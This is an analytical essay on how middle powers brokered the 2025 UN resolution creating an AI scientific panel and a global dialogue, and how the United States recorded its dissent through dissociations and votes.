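# What middle powers could not deliver in UN AI governance after the United States pulled back

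## What a broker can do at the UN, and what the United States rejected in 2025

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, in which each of 193 member states has one vote, created two institutions for artificial intelligence (AI). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or the Panel, consists of 40 experts who are to publish an annual assessment of the technology's opportunities, risks and impacts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, or the Dialogue, is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and other participants discuss how to govern it. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. Both acted as middle powers: states without the weight of the United States or China, which gain influence through coalitions and diplomacy. (Costa Rica is small for the term, but small states can take the same role.)

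The United States let the resolution pass without a vote. Four weeks later it declared that it rejected global governance of AI, and in February 2026 it voted against the appointment of the Panel's members. The middle powers had their two institutions, but the institutions lacked American consent, secure funding, the power to make decisions and any guarantee that they would last. The American position explains only some of these gaps. Others result from divisions among the remaining states or from the UN's own rules and finances.

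### The Global Digital Compact and the four brokers

The plan for a panel and a dialogue predates the second Trump administration. In September 2024 the Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended a scientific panel like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation. It also proposed a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise and work towards a multilateral framework for AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. At the UN's Summit of the Future that month, member states committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. They did not settle how the two bodies would work until 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325.

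Four states did most of the brokering, which means drafting, chairing or mediating so that others can agree. Spain and Costa Rica co-facilitated the 2025 resolution, so their ambassadors ran the negotiation and produced its drafts. El Salvador and Estonia then became Co-Chairs of the Dialogue. Each pair joined a European Union member with a Central American country. This probably helped, because CSIS found that Western governments mostly favored independent experts chosen on merit, while many governments of the Global South wanted states to shape the Panel. In a later Security Council debate, Panama's foreign minister praised Costa Rica and Spain for leading the process in an inclusive and balanced way (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025).

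### How the Assembly agrees on a text

Most draft resolutions each come from a single state. For some subjects, the Assembly asks its President to lead the talks, and the President appoints one or more ambassadors as facilitators. A handbook for delegates from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs describes their tools. After each round, a facilitator can circulate a "compilation text", where square brackets show which state wants which words added or cut. Paragraphs that everyone accepts are marked "agreed", and those that still need final approval from governments are marked "agreed ad referendum". Near the end, the draft goes into a "silence procedure", and if no state objects before the deadline, the text counts as agreed. The President can then submit it in his or her own name. If the talks fail, the Assembly takes a procedural decision, sometimes with a request for more talks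 at a later session.

A facilitator keeps the draft and influences it through small decisions about which proposals reach the next revision, which easy paragraphs to close first so that only the hard ones remain, and when to end discussion and set a deadline. A facilitator can also fall back on "agreed language", which is wording states have already accepted in earlier resolutions. Spain and Costa Rica had plenty of it, since the Compact had already committed everyone to the two bodies.

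The possibility of a vote gives a broker more leverage. One objection is enough to prevent consensus, so every delegation has something close to a veto and can trade it for concessions. But if a state demands too much, the others may call a vote, which it will lose. The majority then has no reason to keep the compromises it had offered, so delegations that stand to lose theirs will press the hold-out to agree, as the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide for student simulations of the Assembly, explains. Most resolutions need only a simple majority of the states voting yes or no, so the United States alone could have denied the Panel and the Dialogue consensus but could not have stopped them.

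Consensus means adoption without a vote. A state can dislike parts of a text and still let it pass, as long as it doesn't object strongly enough to demand a vote. Roughly 80% of Assembly resolutions are adopted this way, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. The Assembly seeks consensus because its recommendations under Article 10 of the UN Charter do not bind states, and governments are most likely to carry out a text if all of them have accepted it. Consensus doesn't change a resolution's legal force, but it does add political weight. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs notes that language from a consensus resolution counts for more in later negotiations than language from one that went to a vote.

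A government that has doubts about a resolution can join the consensus and record those doubts in an explanation of position, which states how it reads the text and what it does not accept. If there was a vote, the statement is called an explanation of vote. Neither statement changes the resolution, but other states can no longer assume that the government agrees with all of it.

A state that dissociates goes a step further, declaring itself outside the consensus on a text or paragraph without blocking adoption. One example is the United States' *Explanation of vote* in the Assembly's disarmament and security committee, at the session that began in September 2025. The US delegation joined consensus on a cybersecurity resolution but repeated its dissociation from five passages of the report behind it, and it complained about the report's references to gender and the UN's development goals.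 Dissociation has no legal effect on other states, but it weakens the passage politically. C-Fam's *The Importance of Consensus at the UN* even argues that a paragraph under such a reservation is technically no longer agreed language. C-Fam is an advocacy group that campaigns over UN wording, so its reading isn't neutral, but it shows what governments hope to gain by dissociating.

In a recorded vote, the UN publishes each state's choice. Any member state can request one, and a single request ends consensus even if the other 192 states wanted it. The resolution still passes if it has the required majority, and it has the same legal status as one adopted by consensus, but its supporters can no longer claim that everyone accepted it. A recorded vote also shows how isolated the losing side is, which may embarrass a government or may be what it wants to show at home.

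The Assembly can bind its members only on money. States must pay the contributions it assesses for the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets, and the United States owes the largest share. If a draft requires new spending, the Secretary-General must first estimate the cost, and the Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, must have a chance to consider it. Budgetary questions also need a two-thirds majority. Drafters sometimes avoid this procedure by adding the phrase "within available resources", but the work may then go unfunded. The only other source of support is voluntary contributions of money or staff from governments, foundations or firms, which a broker can request but cannot compel.

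### What the United States rejected

On 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide. He appealed to the freedom of citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the independence of nations instead of "bureaucratic management". He argued that broad regulation concentrates power, slows innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He also described concern about social equity, climate catastrophe and existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) as an obstacle to progress.

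He repeated and expanded on this position in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said that AI governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He described international efforts as either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination, and named the Dialogue as a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear". He supported regulation within the United States, favoring rules specific to each sector and use, and a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property. He objected to making the rules internationally, and to the officials who would make them.

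Eight days before that speech, a US delegate had told the General Assembly that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The delegate wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the UN's account of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The objection is legally weak. Article 10 lets the Assembly discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter, and the Assembly's rules allow a state to request a vote on whether a draft lies within the Assembly's competence. A simple majority decides that vote, and the United States, which found one ally that day, would surely have lost. The objection is more serious as a view of how a stretched organization should spend its effort. At the Security Council debate, Russia also questioned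 whether AI in general fell within the Council's mandate, though its complaint concerned the Council and its surplus of Western members, not the Assembly.

The administration offers to work with partners it chooses instead of through UN governance. It told the disarmament committee that it welcomed talks with other nations about military AI outside the UN. Kratsios promised in New Delhi that countries adopting American chips, models and data centers would get financing and technical help. CSIS sees this as a strategy to spread American standards without a UN text by having enough countries build on American technology. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives a further motive, accusing international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and yielding to Chinese influence.

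### How good is the American case?

The best argument for the US position concerns who decides at the UN. Authoritarian governments have the same vote as democracies, and countries without an AI industry have the same vote as the United States, whose companies build the leading systems. Bodies that seek consensus tend to agree only on what no member objects to. CSIS, which is not hostile to the Dialogue, calls the 2025 text a "minimum common denominator" and questions how non-democratic states may influence the process. If such a body did produce rules, and they were too cautious, they could harm the countries that most need the technology. Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he described as a source of abundance that the world left unrealized for decades.

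The United States is worried about what could follow the Panel and the Dialogue, so pointing out that neither body binds anyone does not fully answer its objection. When the US delegation opposed a resolution on military AI in late 2025, it warned of "starting down" a path towards a global regime. Supporters of the new bodies have given this worry some grounds. The Advisory Body wanted a dialogue that would work towards a multilateral framework. At the same Security Council debate, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to use the Dialogue to shape global norms, and Panama's foreign minister welcomed the two bodies and then called for an international regulatory framework. Each phrase that states accept also becomes the fallback for the next negotiation, so a government that is certain it does not want a global regime has a reason to object early.

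The main reply is that the United States was rejecting a UN power over AI policy that nobody had created. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised Kratsios for telling the UN that it would not dictate American AI policy, but the Assembly has no means of dictating it and could not give the Panel or the Dialogue a power it lacks. Binding rules would need a treaty, which the United States could decline to join. Kratsios's choice between symbolism and surrender also does not cover every case, because a panel that collects and publishes evidence takes no decision away from any government.

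Defenders of the two bodies also argue that countries cannot govern AI alone. Spain's delegate told the Assembly in February 2026 that AI creates an interdependence requiring "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had earlier given the Security Council examples of harms that might require such frameworks, including help for people who want to make biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control. These harms cross borders, and a country that governs AI only locally has no say over models that companies build abroad. For such harms, the defenders' argument looks stronger than the doctrine that AI should be governed locally. On matters like copyright or AI in schools, local governance seems about right, and it is hard to see what the Assembly would add.

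The American retreat could also leave more room for China, which told the Council that it supported a central role for the UN in governing AI. The AI Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as an American aim, and that is difficult to do while trying to shrink those bodies' role. But the brokers have a problem too, because the more the Dialogue's defenders stress that it can decide nothing, the less reason a government has to care about it. CSIS judged that the American rejection substantially reduced the Dialogue's relevance in the near term.

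### From sponsor to opponent, though not on everything

Eighteen months before Kratsios addressed the Council, the United States was the broker. It sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. News On AIR's *UN General Assembly approves first resolution on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that American diplomats spent months negotiating the text with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba. The resolution was co-sponsored by 123 countries, including China. The American reasoning then was close to the opposite of what came later. In *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*, Harris (2024) wrote that a technology with global impact "requires global action".

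A government could consistently support the principles in the 2024 resolution and oppose the institutions set up by the 2025 one. The Biden administration did not make that distinction. UN News (2024) reported that its ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said the 2024 resolution should complement the negotiations for the Global Digital Compact and the work of the Advisory Body, the two processes that produced the Panel and the Dialogue. The break does not follow party lines either, since during Donald Trump's first term the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, and helped found the Global Partnership on AI. The brokers started with American support and lost it when the administration changed, which better drafting could not have prevented.

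Even so, US delegates still attend UN meetings on AI, speak and vote, although US officials missed the Dialogue's launch in September 2025 (Microsoft and Meta took part). At the meeting where the United States forced a vote on the Panel, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to a UN oversight body without voting. The United States objected that day to the Panel "as currently constituted", which leaves a little room for it to accept a revised one.

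The United States signed the declaration of the New Delhi summit, alongside China, the European Union and the rest of the G7, after refusing to sign the equivalent text in Paris a year earlier. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes this as a sign of possible openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, since the declaration uses both adjectives. The Panel's reports and the Dialogue's discussions are not binding either, so the American objection to them cannot be only about legal force. Unlike the declaration, which was a single statement, the Panel and the Dialogue are continuing UN bodies.

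## The August 2025 resolution: what was agreed and what was left out

Resolution 79/325 gave the Panel and the Dialogue narrow mandates. The Panel reviews existing research and publishes one report a year, without telling governments what to do. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year, and its two Co-Chairs write a summary that governments do not negotiate. The drafts only partly support attributing these weak mandates to American pressure. States had set modest aims in 2024, most of the limiting phrases were in the text by early June 2025, and developing and developed countries disagreed about how much say governments should have over the Panel. American pressure probably mattered most for the paragraph on what the Dialogue should lead to.

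### Eight months of drafting

According to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), the co-facilitators first consulted member states on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office.

The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), an outline they issued on 28 February, already described the Dialogue as a place for discussion on the margins of other UN meetings, with "non-binding outputs". This followed from the 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which states had asked for a panel to promote scientific understanding and a dialogue to foster discussion, but had not agreed to a body that could make decisions.

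Under the outline, the Panel would also have looked ahead at where AI was going, issued early warnings and started research on the skills and resources that countries lacked. The final text dropped these tasks and limits the Panel to analyzing existing research, though it can add short thematic briefs. Because AI changes so fast, giving up the early-warning role may have been the bigger sacrifice, though few people discuss it.

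The Group of 77 and China, which negotiates for more than 130 developing countries, wanted governments to have a larger role. In February and again in March, it proposed a structure like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Government representatives would form a plenary, states would elect a bureau to lead the work, and independent scientists would staff the working groups.

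The co-facilitators did not take it up in their first full draft, called the zero draft, on 19 March. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary from a civil society project on digital policy, describes a Panel in two parts. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to oversee all its publications, and the Assembly would elect 40 advisers to contribute to them. The first Dialogue would take place in New York that September.

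The first revision, dated 15 May, followed five rounds of talks. It was the most ambitious version of the negotiation and much closer to the Group of 77's position. It proposed a "Plenary on AI", a permanent body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, discuss the Panel's work and decide when and where the next Dialogue took place. The Plenary would also elect half of a 20-member committee, the Secretary-General would appoint the other half, and the committee would choose the Panel's 40 experts. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), whenever the Dialogue met in New York, its Co-Chairs would also prepare a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt.

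The Plenary and the appointment committee lasted less than three weeks in the draft. The second revision, on 4 June, removed both. The Secretary-General would now propose 40 names and the Assembly would appoint them. In *Letter from the co-facilitators*, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) told delegations that the new text combined edits from member states with "bridging proposals", the two ambassadors' own attempts at compromise. This makes it hard to tell who weakened what, because a phrase in the draft may come from a powerful state, a group of small ones or the ambassadors themselves.

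The Group of 77 and China said it could not support the compromise draft, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in technology policy, also disliked the draft, but for nearly the opposite reason. It thought the draft now gave states too much control over appointments and civil society too little.

A third revision followed on 24 June and a fourth on 17 July. Another *Letter from the co-facilitators* (2025) accompanied the fourth, putting the text under silence procedure and giving states until 1 p.m. the next day to object. At least one state evidently did, since the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) links to a fifth revision dated 1 August. Important wording had changed again by the time the Assembly's President, Philémon Yang, submitted the final draft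 on 18 August. It is not clear from the published documents who objected in July.

### The changes, clause by clause

The table compares the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), with the United Nations' second, third and fourth revisions of the draft, which have the same title. In the last column, "not known" means that no published document connects the wording to a particular state or group.

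| Subject | Second revision, 4 June | Third revision, 24 June | Fourth revision, 17 July | Resolution, 26 August | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's reports | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Same | Same | Same | Not known |
| Civilian AI only | Mentions that the Compact covers the non-military domain | The resolution "focuses on" non-military AI | The resolution, Panel and Dialogue are "limited to" it | Same as fourth revision | Russia defended the limit at adoption; original proposer not known |
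| UN staff support | "Within existing resources and mandate" | Same, with help from the UN's working group on AI | Same as third revision | Same in substance | Not known; the United Kingdom wanted to contain costs |
| Dialogue's length | Up to two days a year | Same, alternating between Geneva and New York | Same as third revision | Same as third revision | Not known |
| Dialogue's topics | Six | Seven, with open-source AI added and more detail on access to computing | Same seven | Same seven | Capacity-building was the Group of 77's first priority; proposer of open-source AI not known |
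| What the Dialogue leads to | A chapter on AI governance in the 2027 review of the Compact | An Assembly resolution on AI governance | A declaration that governments negotiate | "Common understandings" that governments agree on in consultations | The Group of 77 wanted a clear outcome; the United States objected even to the final wording |
| States' nominations to the Panel | "Due consideration", alongside other nominations | Same | No mention | "Due consideration" | Group of 77 |
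| Limit on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation | Not known |
| Panel's exchanges with the Assembly | Once a year | Up to twice a year | Up to twice, with the Panel's Co-Chairs | Same as fourth revision | The Group of 77 had wanted a plenary of governments |
| Future of both bodies | The Assembly "shall" review them in the Compact review | The Assembly "may" consider and decide on their continuation | Same as third revision | Same as third revision | Not known |

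Adding the word "non-prescriptive" changed little, though it looks like a defeat for anyone who wanted a strong Panel. The first revision had called for a "policy-relevant" report, and CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the extra word among the changes of 4 June. A panel can greatly help or harm a policy debate without making recommendations, and the Compact had asked this one only for assessments. The IPCC describes its own reports in almost the same terms as the revised draft.

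The limit to civilian AI also dates back to 2024. The second revision only recalled that the Compact's commitments concern the non-military domain, but by July the limit applied directly to everything the Panel and the Dialogue do. At the adoption meeting, Russia asked for the limit to be strictly observed and argued that other forums, above all the expert group on autonomous weapons, already dealt with military uses. Global Partners Digital had warned in June that the limit could exclude "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses. The resolution contains no test for where civilian AI ends. The Panel can presumably study a commercial model that an army also uses, but a government that dislikes the findings can now object on procedural grounds.

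Negotiators also cut back the clause on UN support. The zero draft had asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat drawing on the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, its telecommunications agency (the ITU), and UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture. The second revision dropped all three names and added "within existing resources". For anything beyond that, the resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, so the two bodies it created depended on donors from the beginning.

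The Dialogue lost its own list of tasks. The first revision required it to "promote" cooperation and transparency and "identify" ways for AI to serve development. From June it was a platform to "discuss" these subjects and share experience. It also has only two days. If each of the 193 member states spoke for three minutes, the speeches would take almost ten hours, most of two UN working days, and the program also has to include the Panel's report, thematic discussions, and companies and civil society groups. The only guaranteed product is the Co-Chairs' summary. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that this summary has less political weight because states do not negotiate it.

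Paragraph 8, on what should follow the Dialogue, changed the most. The mid-May draft proposed an Assembly declaration. In early June this was reduced to a chapter in a larger review, and in late June it was replaced by a full Assembly resolution, which was stronger than either. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) notes that the planned resolution "proved to be a contentious point", but does not name the states on either side. In July the resolution became a declaration that companies and civil society groups could also endorse. The final text only asks the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings" about priorities. Those understandings would feed into the Assembly's review of the Compact.

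The difference matters because a majority of the Assembly could have adopted a resolution on AI governance over American objections, but a vote cannot make a state share an understanding. A government that refuses therefore has far more power over this outcome than over the one in the third revision. The Assembly can still adopt a resolution whenever enough states want one, but nobody is required to start negotiating it.

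In those same last weeks, negotiators restored the "due consideration" for states' nominations that the fourth revision had left out. The Group of 77 had wanted both a role in nominations and a clear outcome for the Dialogue. It seems to have gained more on nominations than on the outcome, perhaps as part of one bargain, but no published document confirms this.

### Who should have influence over the Panel

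Tony Oweke, who represented the 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, later described the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). The developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance on administration and governance, through what he calls a "tenuous link", and to have more influence over who sat on it. The developed countries "fervently opposed" any way for governments to influence the experts.

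The developing countries had a good case. Governments are more likely to use a scientific report if they helped choose its questions and believe it reflects conditions in their own countries. At the IPCC, governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists remain responsible for judging the evidence. Without such involvement, a panel can publish excellent work that ministries ignore. Developing countries had a particular reason to worry, since most leading AI researchers and companies are elsewhere, and choosing members on scientific reputation alone could easily produce a Panel that knew little about their problems.

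But the IPCC's assessment cycles take six or seven years, and Oweke himself notes that approving its reports has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. IPBES, a similar body for biodiversity, takes about three years. An AI report on that schedule would be out of date before publication. If governments had to approve the report, those with something to hide could also weaken uncomfortable findings. The developed countries had the better argument on approval.

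The Plenary in the first revision would only have discussed the Panel's work and offered input, without approving its reports. This is a much weaker power than governments have at the IPCC, and it would not have delayed an annual report by much. The strong objection to government approval therefore does not apply to everything the Group of 77 asked for.

Removing the Plenary also left the Panel without a body to set its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides these rules, including how to handle conflicts of interest, prepare reports and reach decisions. The negotiators neither wrote such rules into the resolution nor gave the job to someone else. In Oweke's account, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The resolution contains no procedure for settling disagreements among the 40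 experts or for outside review of their drafts. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution sets no consequence for a serious one.

Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion and praised the text for its unusual level of detail. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the resolution is vague about how the experts should work but precise about the details Mishra and Manger had in mind, namely the number of members, their terms, the annual report and the dates of the first meetings. Both accounts come from people close to the negotiating parties. Oweke spoke for the developing countries, and Nicole Manger works on UN AI governance at the German foreign ministry, although she wrote in a personal capacity.

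Governments agreed more easily on limiting the influence of technology companies. The second revision only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the third required them to. The limit of two members per affiliation stops one company from filling the Panel, but there is no limit on members from industry as a whole. Oweke counted four members, out of 40, whose main jobs were at large American technology firms.

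Governments also distrusted the UN's own agencies, and did not need an American objection to want their role limited. Oweke describes the agencies competing for mandates and donations, lobbying governments and giving procedural advice that suited their own interests. Member states therefore wanted UN staff to handle only administration and logistics. They were also unwilling to give the work to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which helps to explain why the final text refers to a working group of many agencies instead.

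### What governments said at the adoption

The Assembly adopted the resolution at its 89th plenary meeting. The United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript and not the official record, includes the delegations' statements. Before the decision, a UN official estimated that some of the new work would cost $60,000 to $100,000 a year from 2026. The official could not estimate the cost of the rest because nobody had settled the arrangements for the meetings. The official also warned that the UN's ability to carry out the mandate would depend on available cash.

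Nine delegations then spoke. Costa Rica, speaking also for Spain, called the two bodies the first pillars of a new multilateral architecture for AI. Others were less enthusiastic. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the process had been "tougher than expected" and that the EU was "not entirely satisfied" with the text. Denmark did not say which parts the EU disliked. On paper, the text met both of the priorities it named: scientific independence for the Panel, and a Dialogue that included companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments.

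Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (2025), said the group was "pleased to join consensus" but warned others not to mistake its flexibility for willingness to give up its core priorities. The most important of these was helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The group also wanted a meaningful part in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and a strong intergovernmental framework to sustain both bodies.

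Iran complained more directly that the negotiators had "largely disregarded" the group's main requests, which included a plenary of governments, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for experts from developing countries. The resolution contains a weaker substitute for each. Governments can question the Panel's Co-Chairs twice a year, the Secretary-General must consider states' nominations, the 2027 consultations may produce common understandings, and donors may pay for travel. On capacity-building, the Dialogue can discuss access to computing power, but no country has to provide any. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* criticized the lack of concrete commitments on money, training and knowledge transfer.

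The United Kingdom and Iran had just joined the consensus on the same paragraph, but they differed on how members should be chosen. The United Kingdom, worried about how others would read the limit of two members per country, insisted that it did not entitle any country to a seat or give any delegation a role in choosing members. Iran said at the same meeting that selection must remain "firmly under the authority of member states".

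The United States also spoke, but the UN's press summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, omits its statement on AI while covering an American vote on another subject. In the transcript, the US delegate thanked Costa Rica and Spain "for so ably steering this text to consensus" and then rejected efforts by global bodies to exert "undue influence" over AI governance. The delegate described the Panel as a non-binding scientific process. The United States dissociated from the references to the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030) in paragraph 4 and to gender in paragraphs 1 and 3. Argentina dissociated from the whole resolution.

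The United States joined the consensus with reservations. The UN General Assembly's record lists the Assembly's President as having submitted the draft. Some commentary wrongly names the United States as the sponsor, probably through confusion with the American resolution of March 2024.

The United States chose not to force a vote on the AI resolution. Later in the same meeting, it demanded a recorded vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. Since it was willing to stand alone on that resolution, it could have done the same on AI, so it evidently considered the AI text tolerable at the time.

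### How much did American pressure matter?

The best evidence for American influence is paragraph 8. The US delegate said it was unnecessary to agree on "areas of common understanding" through intergovernmental consultation, and that doing so would make the Dialogue less open and frank. If the United States objected to common understandings, it must have objected more strongly to a declaration or an Assembly resolution, and the negotiators abandoned both during the summer. The co-facilitators wanted to avoid a vote, which gave the Americans some leverage. The final wording still went further than the United States wanted, but it did not dissociate from paragraph 8, although it did dissociate from passages on gender and development that have much less to do with AI governance.

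Other participants also had reasons to resist a negotiated outcome. The EU wanted companies and civil society to have a real part in the Dialogue, which they would not have in a text negotiated only by governments. Global Partners Digital had urged states in June to avoid "purely state negotiated outcomes". The United States was not necessarily alone in opposing the planned resolution, nor was it necessarily the state that broke the silence in July.

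The resolution kept its references to gender and the development goals, which the administration objects to across the UN. This suggests that American influence had limits. Perhaps the United States used its leverage on paragraph 8 instead, knowing that it could dissociate from the rest without consequences. That would be sensible bargaining, but it would also mean that the United States could not get everything it wanted.

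The United States may also have influenced the drafts less visibly, since brokers who expect an objection may never write down the proposal that would provoke it. Comparing drafts cannot detect this. But the co-facilitators put forward their most ambitious text in mid-May, almost four months into the new administration, and returned to the idea of an Assembly resolution at the end of June. This order suggests that they were not writing mainly to avoid American objections.

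If the US government had been friendlier, the Dialogue might well have been heading for a formal declaration in 2027. The Panel would probably still have lacked agreed working rules and a plenary of governments, which the other developed countries opposed. The UN would have been short of money anyway, though the size of the shortfall depends partly on whether the United States pays its dues.

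## Reservations and votes against: how the United States recorded its dissent

In August 2025 the United States did not block the Panel and the Dialogue, but it recorded reservations about a few paragraphs. Over the next six months it rejected the development goals that the Dialogue is supposed to serve, objected to another UN text for mentioning the Panel, and voted against a resolution on military AI much like one it had supported in 2024. It then forced a vote on the Panel's members and voted against them.

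### Rejecting the Goals behind the Dialogue

In autumn 2025 a US delegate told the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the United States dissociated itself from wording in 16 resolutions because of references to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), gender or the Pact for the Future. These included texts on landmines and on a world without nuclear weapons. The delegate said the Goals were part of a program of "soft global governance" that conflicts with American sovereignty and interests, but that other countries were free to pursue them. The US delegation had proposed replacing "achieving SDGs" with "achieving global prosperity" in many of these texts, but the states in charge of the drafts refused.

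This dissent affects the Dialogue directly, although none of it was about AI. The United Nations summarized the August resolution as creating the Panel and the Dialogue "to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides". CADE notes that the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, will take place alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation for the Goals. When the United States dissociated from the Goals in August, it was therefore rejecting a large part of the Dialogue's stated purpose. A government can attend a meeting whose purpose it rejects, but it will probably do little to help the meeting succeed.

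Spain and Costa Rica probably could not have solved this by writing "global prosperity" instead. The Goals come with specific targets, which developing countries can cite when they ask for training, money or computing power, while nobody has agreed on what global prosperity requires of anyone. The swap would have taken away something the Group of 77 and China valued to gain the goodwill of a government that had other objections to the text.

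The delegate also insisted that the Pact for the Future, the main agreement from the 2024 Summit of the Future, creates no legal obligations. This is correct, since the Pact is an Assembly resolution, so the brokers lost nothing in law, but the statement hurt them politically. Spain and Costa Rica had relied on the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, as wording that every state had already accepted, and the United States was now making clear how little it felt committed by that acceptance.

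The United States also dissociated itself from calls for "equitable geographical and gender representation" in how the UN chooses people, and wanted merit to be the only criterion. Most other governments expected a global panel of experts to be balanced by region, so the brokers could not settle this dispute by rewording the text either.

### The December 2025 review of the information society

On 17 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/173, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). It reviews the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in 2003 and 2005 on internet access and governance. The resolution makes the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting of governments, companies, engineers and civil society, a permanent part of the UN. On AI, it encourages international partnerships for training and for access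 to open models, data and computing power, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Amended Third Committee Text Concerning Rights Of Persons*.

Albania and Kenya co-facilitated the review and nearly failed. They put their third revision under silence procedure, and objections reopened several dozen paragraphs. Objections also reopened a compromise fourth version a few days before the deadline. According to Afnic, the registry for France's .fr internet domain, the Assembly's President then had to intervene. In the end, nobody called a vote.

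The United States explained its position just before the adoption. The transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) shows several levels of disagreement in a speech of a few minutes:

- The US delegate interpreted one phrase, about countries under foreign occupation, as depending on the situation.
- The delegate opposed references to the Global Digital Compact, the Summit of the Future and the Panel.
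- The delegate criticized a planned AI fellowship and research program as more bureaucracy, and objected to language on disinformation, hate speech, climate change, gender and the right to development.
- At the end, the United States dissociated from "any language in the outcome document that is contrary to the positions outlined above".

The last sentence makes it hard to say exactly what the United States accepted. In August it had named the paragraphs it dissociated from, but in December it named none, so other governments must compare each passage with the speech. The United States clearly did not accept the references to the Panel and the AI fellowship. It probably accepts the permanent forum. The delegate had "serious reservations" about international organizations legitimizing international governance of the internet, but strongly supported governance that includes companies and other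 participants, which is how the forum works. The United States also did not block the resolution's estimated cost of $1,429,100, which includes six staff posts.

The delegate gave no reason for not calling a vote. The United States did not always hold back. A United Nations (2025) voting list shows that it and Argentina had cast the only votes that autumn against a committee resolution on information technology for sustainable development. It may have held back on the review because the text contained things it wanted to keep. Breaking the consensus would have freed the Group of 77 and China to seek wording they had given up, such as the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries take on more of the burden. India called the omission of that principle a "dangerous precedent".

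Other countries also raised objections in the Assembly that day, so Albania and Kenya would have faced difficulties in December even without American opposition. Saudi Arabia recorded reservations about passages on gender-based violence and reproductive health. Argentina distanced itself from the UN's 2030 development agenda. India, Iran and Israel complained about how the final negotiations were run.

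In August the US delegate had described the Panel as a non-binding scientific process, but in the speech four months later the United States opposed references to it in a text about the internet. At that point the Panel had no members and had published nothing. The Compact remained part of UN business despite the objection. The outcome document encourages the 2027 meeting on the Compact to consider how the Compact and WSIS processes fit together, according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*.

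### Votes against resolutions on military AI

The August resolution limits the Panel and the Dialogue to civilian AI, so governments discuss military uses elsewhere. Middle powers drafted all three resolutions on military AI that came before the First Committee in autumn 2025.

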